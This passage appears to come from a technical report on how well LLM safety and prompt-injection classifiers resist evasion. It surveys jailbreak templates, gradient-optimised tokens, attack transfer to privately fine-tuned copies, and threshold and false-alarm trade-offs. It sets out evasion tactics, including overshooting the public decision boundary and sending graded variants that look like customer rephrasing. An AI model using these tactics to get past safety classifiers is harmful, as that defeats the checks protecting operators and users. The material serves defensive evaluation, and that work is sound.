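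The developers wrote these prompts and used them while building their own classifier, which scored well on them. The clean and altered sets also seem to contain different mixtures of acceptable prompts, so the changes in false positive rates are only a rough guide. The paper states that it didn't test adaptive attacks.

### Repeated tries

Attackers can get many more unsafe requests past a classifier by trying every item on a static list instead of just one. In the test with 84 jailbreak templates, Llama Guard 3 8B's average miss rate was 10%, but each of the 100 unsafe prompts got past it with at least one template. The same was true of nine of the 15 models.

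The number of attempts explains most of this. If each template has a 10% chance of working and the chances are independent, the probability that all 84 fail is 0.9^84, or about 0.01%. With a 5% chance per template, an attacker would still succeed about 99% of the time. The chances aren't independent in practice, but the example shows why a low average success rate per attempt can look reassuring even when an attacker who tries many templates almost always succeeds.

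An attacker with the weights can make all 84 tries in private. *WARD* (2026), which presents a classifier for web-browsing agents, also reports that attacks on existing classifiers succeeded more often when the attacker was allowed more tries.

Five models largely withstood the complete list of templates: MD-Judge, a version of Llama Guard fine-tuned by NVIDIA, and all the Granite Guardian models except the 3 2B version, which let 8% of the prompts through. The five also flagged many safe requests in the same templates, up to 89% in the case of MD-Judge. An operator may be happy with that, since ordinary customers have little reason to use a jailbreak template. The more serious worry is that the classifiers had learned to recognise the templates themselves, many of which are easy to find online.

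Bassani and Sanchez tested this suspicion on a published attack that sets the request inside layers of fiction. None of the Granite Guardian models missed more than 2% of the prompts in the original version. The researchers then reworded the template once by hand, keeping its logic. When they counted a prompt as missed if any of five fictional settings got it through, Granite Guardian 3 2B missed 98%, and the other three Granite Guardian models missed between 29% and 52%. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from 15% to 68%.

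### Optimised attacks

In their last test, Bassani and Sanchez gave the attacker white-box access. They applied a method developed for jailbreaking language models to the classifiers. The method uses gradients to search for tokens that, when added to an unsafe prompt, make the classifier label the prompt safe.

One added token was enough to deceive the models 44.5% of the time on average. With no alteration they missed about 7% of the same prompts, so the token accounts for most of the failures. Averaging the paper's results for longer additions gives 78% for two tokens and 96% for four. The models differed widely at one token and very little at four:

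| Classifier | Unaltered | Best keyword disguise | Indirect wording | One optimised token | Four optimised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 7% | 9% | 8% | 93% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 3% | 41% | 100% |
| NVIDIA's Llama Guard Defensive | 0% | 30% | 21% | 15% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 32% | 32% | 54% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 64% | 49% | 61% | 97% |
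| MD-Judge | 3% | 64% | 39% | 78% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 65% | 50% | 97% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of the 100 unsafe prompts that the classifier missed. Testing with a weak attack can be misleading. Granite Guardian 3.1 2B's evasion rate was 8% with one token and 93% with four, even though IBM had included inputs from this attack method in the training data for the Granite Guardian models, according to Bassani and Sanchez. It isn't possible to tell from the paper's results whether that training explains the models' better resistance to a single token.

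Other kinds of defence show the same gap between static and adaptive results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the 12, including Prompt Guard, more than 90% of the time.

The evidence on the newest classifiers is more limited. Young, Oblakov and colleagues, and Suleymanov and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard on inputs that nobody had optimised against them. The evasion rates in these tests are best read as lower bounds for an attacker who has the weights. Results for older models give no reason to expect the true rates to be close to those bounds.

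### What the rates leave out

With only 100 prompts, 54 misses are compatible with a true miss rate from about 44% to 63%, and zero misses with a rate as high as 3%. *Know Thy Judge* used just 50 harmful responses, so each one changes its miss rates by 2 percentage points. Samples of this size are too small to distinguish two classifiers with similar scores, but large enough to distinguish 1 miss from 100.

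The prompts are also unusually easy to classify because Bassani and Sanchez chose very unsafe requests. They warn that the same classifiers may do worse on more deceptive ones. In their view, the test can reveal weaknesses but can't establish that a classifier is robust. They tested only English prompts and mostly models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Classifiers are also hard to compare because evaluators usually use each one's default threshold, and some defaults are stricter than others. ShieldGemma 9B missed 28% of the unaltered unsafe prompts and flagged none of the safe ones, so a lower threshold might have caught more unsafe prompts without flagging many safe ones.

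Bassani and Sanchez didn't check whether the inputs that evaded the classifiers still worked on a language model. The model might well refuse a plainly unsafe request with one token added, or fail to decode a cipher. They think one added string could defeat both the classifier and the language model, because the original method used 20 tokens to jailbreak language models and four were nearly always enough for the classifiers.

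Researchers who do check the language model's answer often have another classifier judge it, which can inflate the results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines 6,642 responses from language models under attack, all marked as harmful by an automatic judge. Human labellers agreed in 1,437 cases, or about 22%. They counted a response as harmful if the model had tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked, so the share of useful answers was probably lower.

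The paper also tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a balanced selection of these responses. Their accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give. For one of them, JailJudge, the AUC on responses from one language model ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it accurate. The selection was hard because it left out the clear refusals that the first judge had already labelled harmless. Even so, the results are a reason to distrust attack success rates that no person has checked.

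Finally, a safety classifier may be one of several layers of defense. Suppose the bank's input classifier misses 54% of attacks, the language model complies with 20% of those, and a second classifier misses 10% of the harmful responses. If the layers fail independently, about 1% of attacks succeed.

Classifiers may not fail independently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict. A bank that adds a second classifier that misses similar attacks will therefore get less protection than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

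## How attacks on public weights carry over to a fine-tuned copy

If a bank fine-tunes a public classifier and keeps the new weights private, attackers can't download the exact model it runs. An attack optimised on the public weights may therefore fail on the bank's copy. Whether it fails depends on how similarly the two models respond to the same edits to the input, and fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the public weights they started from.

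### Turning the weight vector

The linear classifier in the earlier example had two features, with weights 3 and 4. An input scored 10 above the threshold, and the shortest change that evaded the classifier had length 2. Suppose the bank's copy has weights 1.45 and 4.79, and the same input still scores 10 above the threshold. The copy's weight vector has the same length as the public one, 5, but points 20 degrees away from it, so the boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs is still at distance 2 from the input, but in a direction 20 degrees away from the original.

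An attacker who has only the public weights lowers the features by 1.2 and 1.6, which reduces the public score by exactly 10. The same change reduces the copy's score by 1.2 × 1.45 + 1.6 × 4.79, or about 9.4, so the input stays about 0.6 above the threshold and the copy flags it. If the attacker increases the length of the change from 2 to 2.13, the input gets past the copy.

In general, only the part of a change that lies along the copy's own weight vector lowers the copy's score. If fine-tuning turns the vector by an angle θ, a change along the public direction needs a length of

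2 / cos θ.

| Turn | Length needed | Extra length | Smallest weight change that could cause the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | none | none |
| 20° | 2.13 | 6% | 34% of the vector's length |
| 40° | 2.61 | 31% | 64% |
| 60° | 4.00 | 100% | 87% |
| 80° | 11.52 | 476% | 98% |
| 90° | no length works | – | 100% |

An attack that stops at the public boundary fails if fine-tuning turns that boundary even slightly. An attacker who expects a fine-tuned copy can overshoot instead. A change of length 2.5 works for any turn up to about 37 degrees, so the attacker doesn't have to know the angle. A bank that tested its copy only with attacks that stop at the public boundary would see nearly all of them fail and might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made it robust.

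Overshooting in text requires a larger edit, which is more likely to spoil the request or make it look odd. The results for optimised tokens suggest that this drawback can be small. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests, four added tokens evaded the classifiers more than twice as often as one. An attacker who uses four tokens where one would have been enough may have a good deal of margin, though Bassani and Sanchez didn't test the attacks on fine-tuned copies.

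The example keeps the boundary at distance 2 to isolate the effect of the turn. Fine-tuning can also move the boundary closer or farther away, and the length needed changes in proportion.

### Gradient alignment

A neural network has no single weight vector to turn, but it has a gradient at each input, and the same calculation applies to gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked it out for attacks built on one model and used against another. Let g₁ be the gradient of the public classifier's score at some input, and g₂ the gradient of the copy's score at the same input. An attacker takes a small step of length ε in the direction that lowers the public score fastest. The copy's score then falls by about

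ε × |g₂| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between g₁ and g₂. An attacker with the copy's own weights would step directly against g₂ and lower the score by ε × |g₂|. Dividing the first result by the second leaves cos θ, so the cosine is the share of the white-box effect that carries over. At 20 degrees the attack keeps 94% of its effect, and at 60 degrees it keeps half.

Whether the attack succeeds depends on both the cosine and |g₂|, which measures how sensitive the copy is to small edits. If a white-box attack could lower the copy's score by three times the amount needed, an attack with half that effect would still succeed. In the experiments, models with smaller gradients were harder to fool than others trained with the same algorithm.

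Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digit recognition and Android malware detection. In the malware test, the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, since removing one might stop the app working. The researchers set each classifier's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.5%. In both tests, attacks carried over better between models whose gradients were better aligned.

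The attacker trained a separate model for practice and never queried the target. In the digit test, attacks from practice models trained on 20% of the attacker's data transferred about as well as those from models trained on all of it. The paper concludes that an attacker can fool most of these classifiers with little more than a small amount of data similar to the target's. An attacker with the public classifier has a better starting point, because the bank fine-tuned its copy from that same model.

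Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when they push the model as far as possible towards the wrong answer within a fixed budget than when they make the smallest possible change, for the same reason that overshooting works in the linear example. Attacks built on irregular, highly flexible models transferred less well on average, because they tended to exploit quirks that other models didn't share. A fine-tuned copy may be an exception, since it inherits many of its quirks from the public model.

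The formula assumes that the score changes linearly over the whole step. This is reasonable for tiny changes to pixels but less so for text, where replacing a word is a large step. The angle also varies between inputs, so a copy could have an average angle of 50 degrees and still respond almost exactly like the public model to the inputs an attacker cares about.

### Why a copy stays close

Fine-tuning starts from the public weights and usually changes them in small steps that reduce the model's errors on the operator's examples. Once the model handles those examples well, further training tends to change little else.

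In a linear classifier trained the usual way, each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own features. A feature that is zero in every fine-tuning example therefore keeps its public weight. An attack that relies only on features absent from the bank's traffic lowers the copy's raw score by as much as it lowers the public model's.

Suppose a classifier has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.5, which again gives a vector of length 5. The bank's messages contain only 20 of these features, and fine-tuning reduces all 20 of their weights to zero. This turns the vector by only 27 degrees. If the boundary stays at distance 2, an attack along the public direction needs a length of 2.24 instead of 2 to reach it.

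Two unrelated vectors would be much farther apart. If they pointed in random directions, an attack built on one would typically keep at most around 8% of its effect on the other. The gradients of two classifiers trained separately to detect the same attacks will usually align to some degree, but these classifiers lack the shared starting point that a public model and its fine-tuned copy have.

A neural network uses the same weights to process many different inputs, so fine-tuning a classifier on traffic about transfers and card payments can also make it better or worse at detecting a jailbreak. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't target the attacks that work on the public model, because the training data doesn't normally identify them.

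### Image classifiers fine-tuned from public networks

By 2020, image-recognition developers had long been adapting public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to their own tasks. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) tested whether an attacker with only the public network could fool the adapted versions.

The researchers adapted a public network, ResNet-18, to recognise dog breeds, bird species, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. The attack altered each image to produce an extreme response in the last layer before the public network's output. It required no knowledge of the new task, not even its list of categories. The researchers counted the attack as successful when an adapted network classified the original image correctly and the altered one incorrectly.

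They compared several training methods, including two that deliberately hold the copy near the public network. L2SP penalises changes to the weights, while DELTA penalises changes to the network's features, the numbers that its internal layers compute from an image. Averaging the paper's results over the five tasks gives these figures:

| Training method | Average attack success | Range over the five tasks | Average accuracy on unaltered images |
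|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer only | 92% | 86–96% | 77% |
| DELTA | 74% | 44–96% | 83% |
| L2SP | 64% | 17–94% | 82% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56% | 14–89% | 82% |
| Training from scratch | 6% | 3–7% | 68% |

Chin and colleagues found that attack success fell as the copy moved further from the public network, measured in either weights or features. The attack could change each pixel by as much as 40% of its range, but networks trained from scratch still classified nearly all the altered images correctly, so the changes hadn't simply made the images unrecognisable.

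Ordinary fine-tuning protected some copies. On the flower task, the attack succeeded 86% of the time when only the last layer was new and 14% of the time after full fine-tuning. On the dog task, full fine-tuning lowered the rate only from 96% to 89%. The dog photographs came from ImageNet, so the public network already suited the task and may have needed little change. If a bank fine-tunes a safety classifier to keep detecting the same kinds of attack, its case is probably closer to the dog task.

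The paper's proposed remedy starts with random weights instead of the public ones and trains the new network to imitate the public network's features on the operator's images. Imitation alone still passes on some of the weakness. When the DELTA method was used with random starting weights, attacks succeeded 32% of the time on average. Chin and colleagues therefore made the imitation less exact by randomly leaving out features during training and averaging the weights from many training stages. This cut the average success rate of attacks to 7%. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of DELTA's on four tasks and fell by 6 points on the dog task.

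A bank would find this remedy hard to apply to a text classifier. Starting from random weights would discard the general knowledge of language that the base model learned from huge amounts of text, and a few thousand support messages couldn't replace it. It would be more practical to start from a different base model and train it on safety data, but the bank would then lose the benefit of the public classifier's training. The low success rate also applies only to attacks built on the public network, so it doesn't show how well the new network would resist someone who had its weights.

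### Related and unrelated networks

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks on three kinds of target: a fine-tuned copy of the attacker's network, a network fine-tuned from the same third network as the attacker's, and a network trained independently. In one experiment, the attacker's network was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, and the target had to recognize digits from another collection.

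Under the largest alterations in this experiment, the independent network classified more than 80% of the images correctly, the sibling 70.59%, and the fine-tuned copy only 17.53%. The copy is an extreme case, because the researchers fine-tuned it on just 74 images, which may have left it close to the public model. In other tasks with more training data, fine-tuned copies also did much worse than independent networks under the strongest transferred attacks.

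The sibling result is relevant if an attacker fine-tunes the public classifier on their own data and practises on that copy, because it and the bank's copy would then be siblings. But the evidence on siblings is mixed. In one experiment, where the shared ancestor had learned from very different images, attacks transferred less well between siblings than between independent networks, after adjusting for how easy each target was to attack directly.

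The "two sides" in the title are this risk and a benefit of fine-tuning. When attackers had the target's own weights, fine-tuned networks withstood attacks better than those trained from scratch. In one task, accuracy under attack was 84.96% with fine-tuning and 50.86% without it. When the source network was trained on more similar images, the copy was harder to attack directly but easier to attack through its source.

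In the experiment with 74 images, attacks built on the source network worked better on the copy than attacks built on the copy itself. This advantage is somewhat doubtful because the direct attack took only a single step along the gradient, and a stronger direct attack might have removed much of it. An attacker with the copy's weights can also use the source network, so the result mainly shows that the single-step attack was weak.

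Training only a new last layer leaves most of the public model unchanged. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, attacked such a classifier through its public layers and raised its error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so knowing the public layers accounted for about half of the increase.

### What frozen layers pass on

A fine-tuned copy can inherit the public model's robustness as well as its weaknesses. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on how much damage an attack can do when the operator freezes the public layers and trains only a new last layer. The limit covers attackers who have all the copy's weights, so it isn't restricted to attacks transferred from the public model.

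Let g(x) be the features that the frozen layers compute for an input x, and let δ be any small change that the attacker may make. For each input, one can look for the change that moves the features farthest and record the distance

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖.

The average of these distances over a set of inputs measures how sensitive the public layers are. The paper shows that an attack can increase the copy's average error, as measured by its training objective, by at most this sensitivity multiplied by two constants. One constant depends on the size of the last layer's weights, and the other depends on the training objective. An attack therefore can't do much harm if small edits barely change the features, whatever task the new layer performs.

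A second result applies to individual inputs. Suppose the copy's raw score for "malicious" is 10 higher than its score for "benign", and the difference between the two labels' weight vectors has length 5. An edit must then move the features by more than 10/5 = 2 to change the verdict. This is the same distance calculation as in the linear example, applied to the network's features instead of the input.

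The guarantee can miss images that withstand attack. In a test on small photographs, 42.2% of the images withstood attack, including all of the 13.4% that met the guarantee's condition. Sensitive public layers don't prove that a copy is weak, but they rule out using the guarantee as evidence that it is strong.

Full fine-tuning changes the features, so a limit calculated beforehand no longer holds. Nern and colleagues started with adversarially trained networks and found that full fine-tuning could leave them either less or more robust than training only a new last layer. In the test on small photographs, accuracy under attack was 42.2% with a new last layer and 3.9% after full fine-tuning. With a different starting network and pictures of clothing, it was 0% with a new last layer and 63.5% after full fine-tuning. A network's results with a new last layer didn't predict its results after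 full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning kept more robustness than a new last layer where the public layers had been very sensitive beforehand, which the paper reports as a first sign that sensitivity could help an operator choose between the two methods.

The theory currently gives little reason to expect fine-tuned safety classifiers to be robust. Most of the classifiers that Bassani and Sanchez tested had almost no robustness to optimised tokens, so their frozen layers would have little robustness to pass on to a fine-tuned copy.

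### Text classifiers and language models

Some evidence from text classifiers suggests that fine-tuning can stop an attack from working. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched a public language model for short phrases that would mislead classifiers built from it. Against classifiers with a conventional new output layer, these phrases did little better than random words, succeeding about 9% of the time compared with 7%, averaged over six tasks.

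The same approach succeeded 49.9% of the time against classifiers that classify text by filling in a missing word, as the base model was trained to do. Full fine-tuning changed all the weights in both designs, so changing the weights wasn't enough to stop the attack. The success rates probably differ because the two designs kept different amounts of the base model's original behaviour. Prompt Guard resembles the conventional design, while ShieldGemma is closer to the missing-word design because it compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word.

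The 9% is little reassurance for an operator of Prompt Guard, because the attackers in that experiment had only the base model, which had never learned the task. Someone attacking the bank has the public classifier, including its output layer and its training to detect attacks, and the bank's copy normally starts with both.

Attacks transfer unreliably between language models from different developers. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that strings optimised on one group of models worked inconsistently on others. Transfer appears to be better between related models, as *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreak prompts optimised on a pretrained model transferred better to models fine-tuned from it than prompts optimised on unrelated models did.

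In two other studies of safeguards, attackers who lacked the target's weights still benefited from practising on other systems. *STACK* (AAAI 2026) reports attacks that evaded a safeguard pipeline in 33% of cases without prior contact with it. Hackett and colleagues (2025) found that access to public detectors helped them attack a closed one.

These experiments make it likely that many attacks will carry over to the bank's copy, but the bank can't use them to estimate what share. None of them compares a public safety classifier with a private copy fine-tuned on an operator's traffic, and the image results alone range from 14% to 89% for ordinary fine-tuning.

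### Personal spam filters

The hope that private training will hinder attackers predates language models. In his 2002 essay *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham proposed filters that learn from each user's mail how strongly each word suggests spam. He expected personal filters to be more accurate and to let users decide what counted as spam. He also argued that they would make it hard for spammers to tune their messages, because a message that got past one person's filter might not get past another's.

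Many everyday words count as evidence of legitimate mail in almost every personal spam filter, though others, such as a colleague's name, may do so for one user and not another. A spammer could use the shared words without seeing a particular user's filter.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek got half of the blocked spam past the filter by adding 150 words or fewer, without any feedback from it. When the attacker could send test messages to the filter and learn the results, 30 words were enough. An attacker could therefore succeed without seeing the filter by adding more words, and feedback made most of those extra words unnecessary. Lowd and Meek didn't compare personal filters with shared ones, so their figures don't show how much protection personal training adds.

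### Queries and leaks

An attacker can still send messages to the bank's chatbot when the weights are private, and this query access is much more useful to someone who also has the public classifier. Without the public classifier, an attacker needs many queries to find the best direction in which to change a message. The public weights provide an approximate direction without any queries, so the attacker only has to find out how far to go in that direction.

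Suppose the attacker prepares four versions of an input, with changes of length 2, 2.5, 3.2 and 4 along the public direction, and submits them in that order. If fine-tuning has turned the weight vector by 60 degrees or less and the boundary is still at distance 2, at least one version gets through. The bank could notice 200 attempts from one account, but three blocked messages followed by a successful one look much like a customer rephrasing a question.

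Text has no such neat scale of lengths. An attacker can still prepare a varied set of inputs that score far below the threshold on the public classifier, discard any that spoil the request, and send only the rest to the bank. Each answer also gives the attacker a labelled example of the copy's behaviour, and with enough examples the attacker can fine-tune the public classifier to imitate the copy more closely.

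Limiting attempts and hiding scores make this slower, and both protect a fine-tuned copy more than an unmodified public classifier. An attacker can develop an attack on the public classifier entirely on their own computer, but may need some feedback from the bank to attack a fine-tuned copy. Private fine-tuning therefore gives the bank a chance to detect the attacker, provided it watches for repeated attempts.

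If the copy's weights leak, the bank loses the advantage of fine-tuning, because the attacker has white-box access and no longer has to guess how the copy differs from the public model. A leak of the training data could do nearly as much damage, because the starting weights are public and the attacker can repeat the fine-tuning. The result might not match the bank's copy exactly, but it would probably be closer to it than the public model is.

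Retraining after a leak doesn't fully restore secrecy if the bank starts from the same public weights. In the linear example, if the old and new copies each lie 20 degrees from the public classifier, they are at most 40 degrees apart. If the new boundary is also at distance 2, an attack built on the leaked copy needs a length of at most 2.61 to cross it.

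## What training on one's own traffic changes in the classifier's decisions

Fine-tuning could make the bank's copy harder to evade, even if every attack on the public classifier carried over to it, by letting the bank lower its threshold without blocking more customers. This benefit doesn't depend on secrecy, so in principle it would survive a leak of the weights.

### Why a public classifier misjudges one application's traffic

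Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A classifier learns whatever patterns separate acceptable from unacceptable examples in its training set, and some of those patterns hold only in that set. Meta trained the first Prompt Guard on web text, user prompts, instructions for language models and collections of attacks. A bank's customers write blunt commands about killing or overriding transfers. If commands like these came mostly from attackers in the training data, the classifier will give the customers' commands attack scores that are too high.

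The card for that model gives results on five test sets:

| Test set | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks from the same sources as the training data | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections from the same sources | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks in English | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks, including translated ones | 91.5% | 5.3% |
| Unfamiliar injections hidden in documents | 71.4% | 1.0% |

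The false positive rate is almost ten times as high on the unfamiliar English jailbreaks as on familiar ones, while recall is only 2.4 percentage points lower. On the hidden injections, the main change is lower recall.

Other classifiers also both miss attacks and flag harmless inputs. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of prompt-injection detectors, one small neural network missed most of the attacks in computer code but flagged few harmless inputs. A simpler model based on word counts handled the code but flagged too many harmless legal texts. Even within one subject, the difficulty of the material can greatly affect how often a classifier flags harmless inputs. The classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam collection, and 26.05% of those in the much harder GPQA. Larger versions of the classifier generally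 made fewer of these mistakes, so some errors that seem to come from a lack of local knowledge may instead come from a lack of capacity.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, a false positive rate of 3.9% can make most flags false alarms. If an application receives a million requests a day and 0.1% of them are attacks, it receives 1,000 attacks and 999,000 acceptable requests. At the rates for familiar jailbreaks, Prompt Guard would catch 999 attacks and raise 3,996 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are attacks, would be 20%. At the rates for unfamiliar English jailbreaks, it would catch 975 attacks and raise 38,961 false alarms, for a precision of 2.4%.

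Nearly all of the difference in precision comes from the false positive rate. With the lower recall of 97.5% and the lower false positive rate of 0.4%, precision would still be 19.6%.

This calculation compares one unmodified model's results on two test sets, so it doesn't test the effect of fine-tuning. The results on the familiar set are also better partly because the attacks are familiar, and the bank can't assume that the attacks it faces will be.

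*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) calls the scarcity of attacks the base rate problem and argues that detectors need extremely low false positive rates. It evaluates detectors at false positive rates between 1% and 0.05%. In the example above, 0.05% would mean about 500 false alarms a day.

Even a fine-tuned classifier can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-GEOInjection*, published by Euanyu on Hugging Face, is a version of Prompt Guard 2 fine-tuned to find injections in documents that an application retrieves. When half of the test documents contained attacks, about 3% of its flags were false alarms. When a tenth did, between 25% and 34% were, depending on the type of attack, although the false positive rate rose only from 2.8% to about 3.5%. If one document in 1,000 carried an attack, a false positive rate of 3.5% and a recall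 of 90% would make more than 97% of the flags false.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

When an operator sets the threshold to limit false alarms, a few ordinary messages with very high scores can push the threshold so high that the classifier misses most of the attacks it could otherwise catch.

Meta's comparison of Prompt Guard 1 with the larger Prompt Guard 2 is an extreme case. On a private set of English jailbreaks, the AUC rose from 0.987 to 0.998, which looks like a small refinement. Recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. (Chennabasappa and colleagues print 0.98 for the newer model's AUC, probably because a digit is missing.)

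The AUC hides this because it averages recall over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, and rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range. A classifier that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would have an AUC of 0.99 but be useless to an operator who couldn't accept a false positive rate above 1%.

The ranking of classifiers by AUC can reverse when they are compared at a low false positive rate. Of the five existing detectors that Jacob and colleagues tested, the first version of Prompt Guard had the highest AUC, 0.874. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 12.8% of the injections, while InjecGuard, with an AUC of 0.765, caught 20.4%. At the same false positive rate, Prompt Guard had caught 71.4% of Meta's hidden injections and 21.2% of its private jailbreaks. These tests used different attacks, and they set the threshold on different harmless inputs.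 Jacob and colleagues also counted only the jailbreak label as a detection, on the advice of the model's developers, whereas Meta counted either label for the hidden injections.

### The energy-based loss

Meta attributes the jump in recall to a new loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The function adapts an idea that Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) to help image classifiers recognise pictures unlike those they were trained on.

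Because a classifier's probabilities reflect only the differences between its raw numbers, 4 for "benign" and 0 for "malicious" give the same 98.2% probability of "benign" as 12 and 8. The energy of an input keeps the information that the probability discards. With two labels and the simplest settings it is

E(x) = −log[exp(z1) + exp(z2)],

where z1 and z2 are the raw numbers. The energies in the two cases are about −4.02 and −12.02. In an example from the paper, a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one received almost the same top probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

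Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers to widen that gap. To the usual loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct label, they added a multiple of

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))².

The first term penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above a limit m_in, and the second penalises unfamiliar ones whose energy is below a limit m_out. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, classifiers trained with the new loss wrongly accepted 3.32% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 8.53% for an earlier training method.

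Meta's version penalises large negative energies on benign prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues push the energy of familiar inputs down. The usual loss keeps falling as the raw output for "benign" rises, so a model can keep lowering it by learning the peculiarities of its training examples. An ordinary message from a new application lacks those peculiarities and may get a much higher risk score. The penalty removes the reward for extreme confidence, and Meta reports that this discourages overfitting to the benign examples and improves precision on unfamiliar data.

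It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new loss, because Meta published no experiment that changed the loss alone. It also enlarged the training data, changed the tokenizer and narrowed the task to explicit attempts to override instructions, which is what the private test measures. The gap between the two generations was smaller in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for testing AI agents. With thresholds set so that false alarms reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, Prompt Guard 1 prevented 67.6% of attacks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2%.

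Fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 with the usual loss omits the penalty. The fine-tuned model could then become overconfident about the bank's current messages and do worse when customers ask about something new.

### What a lower threshold gains

Suppose the public classifier's raw scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for the bank's acceptable messages and 3 for attacks. For a 1% false positive rate, the bank must set the threshold at 2.33. This is 0.67 below the attack mean, so recall is 75%.

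Now suppose fine-tuning teaches the classifier that the bank's odd phrases are harmless, and the standard deviation of the acceptable messages' scores shrinks to 0.6 while the attacks' scores stay the same. The threshold for a 1% false positive rate drops to 0.6 × 2.33, or 1.40, and recall rises to 95%. To get past the classifier, an attacker now has to lower the average attack's score by 1.60 instead of 0.67.

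The bank gets this only if it moves the threshold. The table uses the same million requests a day, with 1,000 attacks:

| | Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | False alarms a day | Reduction an average attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public classifier | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 9,990 | 0.67 |
| Copy, lower threshold | 1.40 | 1% | 95% | 9,990 | 1.60 |
| Copy, old threshold | 2.33 | 0.005% | 75% | about 50 | 0.67 |

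The bank's choice of threshold determines how much of the improvement goes to customers' convenience and how much to security. With the old threshold, false alarms almost disappear and precision rises from 7% to about 93%, but attacks get through exactly as often as before. A bank with a small review team may well prefer that. A threshold of 1.86 is a compromise, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 87%.

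The 95% applies to unadapted attacks. If an attacker lowers every attack's score by 1, the evasion rate is 63% against the public classifier and 27% against the copy with the lower threshold. If the attacker lowers the scores by 3, the rates are 99% and 92%. The lower threshold therefore helps most against moderately effective edits. The optimised tokens that got nearly every prompt past the classifiers in Bassani and Sanchez's tests may be among the stronger edits, against which it helps less.

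Two assumptions in the example favour fine-tuning. Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution, and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends entirely on the highest-scoring 1% of ordinary messages. Fine-tuning that only improves the scores of the other 99% doesn't move the threshold. If the bank has 1,000 labelled messages, its estimate of the threshold depends on the ten with the highest scores.

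The other assumption is that fine-tuning doesn't change the attacks' scores. If their average fell from 3 to 2, recall at the new threshold would be 73%, slightly worse than before fine-tuning. This could happen if the copy learned to give lower scores to anything that looks like banking. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety classifiers more generally.

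### Why a larger drop in score may not need a larger edit

The attacker edits the input, not the score. As in the linear example, the smallest edit that works has a size of roughly

(score − threshold) / |g|,

where |g| is the score's sensitivity, the length of its gradient. If |g| is 1 both before and after fine-tuning, the average attack in the example needs an edit of size 0.67 against the public classifier and 1.60 against the copy. If fine-tuning raises |g| to 2.4, the edit against the copy is back to 0.67. At a sensitivity of 3 it is 0.53, and the copy is easier to evade although its recall on unaltered attacks has risen from 75% to 95%.

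A wider gap between attack scores and the threshold can leave every decision unchanged. For example, multiplying every score by two doubles both the threshold and the gap.

Fine-tuning can raise sensitivity because the copy can easily separate the bank's messages from known attacks by putting large weights on a few telling words. An attacker could then try to evade it by replacing those words. Fine-tuning can also lower sensitivity if the copy learns to ignore the ways in which customers' messages vary, because an attacker can no longer exploit those variations. Which effect is stronger depends on the data and the training, and the false positive rate doesn't measure either effect.

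An operator can't tell which of two classifiers is harder to evade by comparing their thresholds, because the thresholds reflect how confidently each model scores its inputs. Euanyu set the fine-tuned copy's threshold at 0.9808, far above the usual default of 0.5, to keep the false positive rate at or below 2% on development data. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the first Prompt Guard's threshold to 0.99988 to reach a false positive rate of about 1% on their data.

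### Using one's own traffic without training

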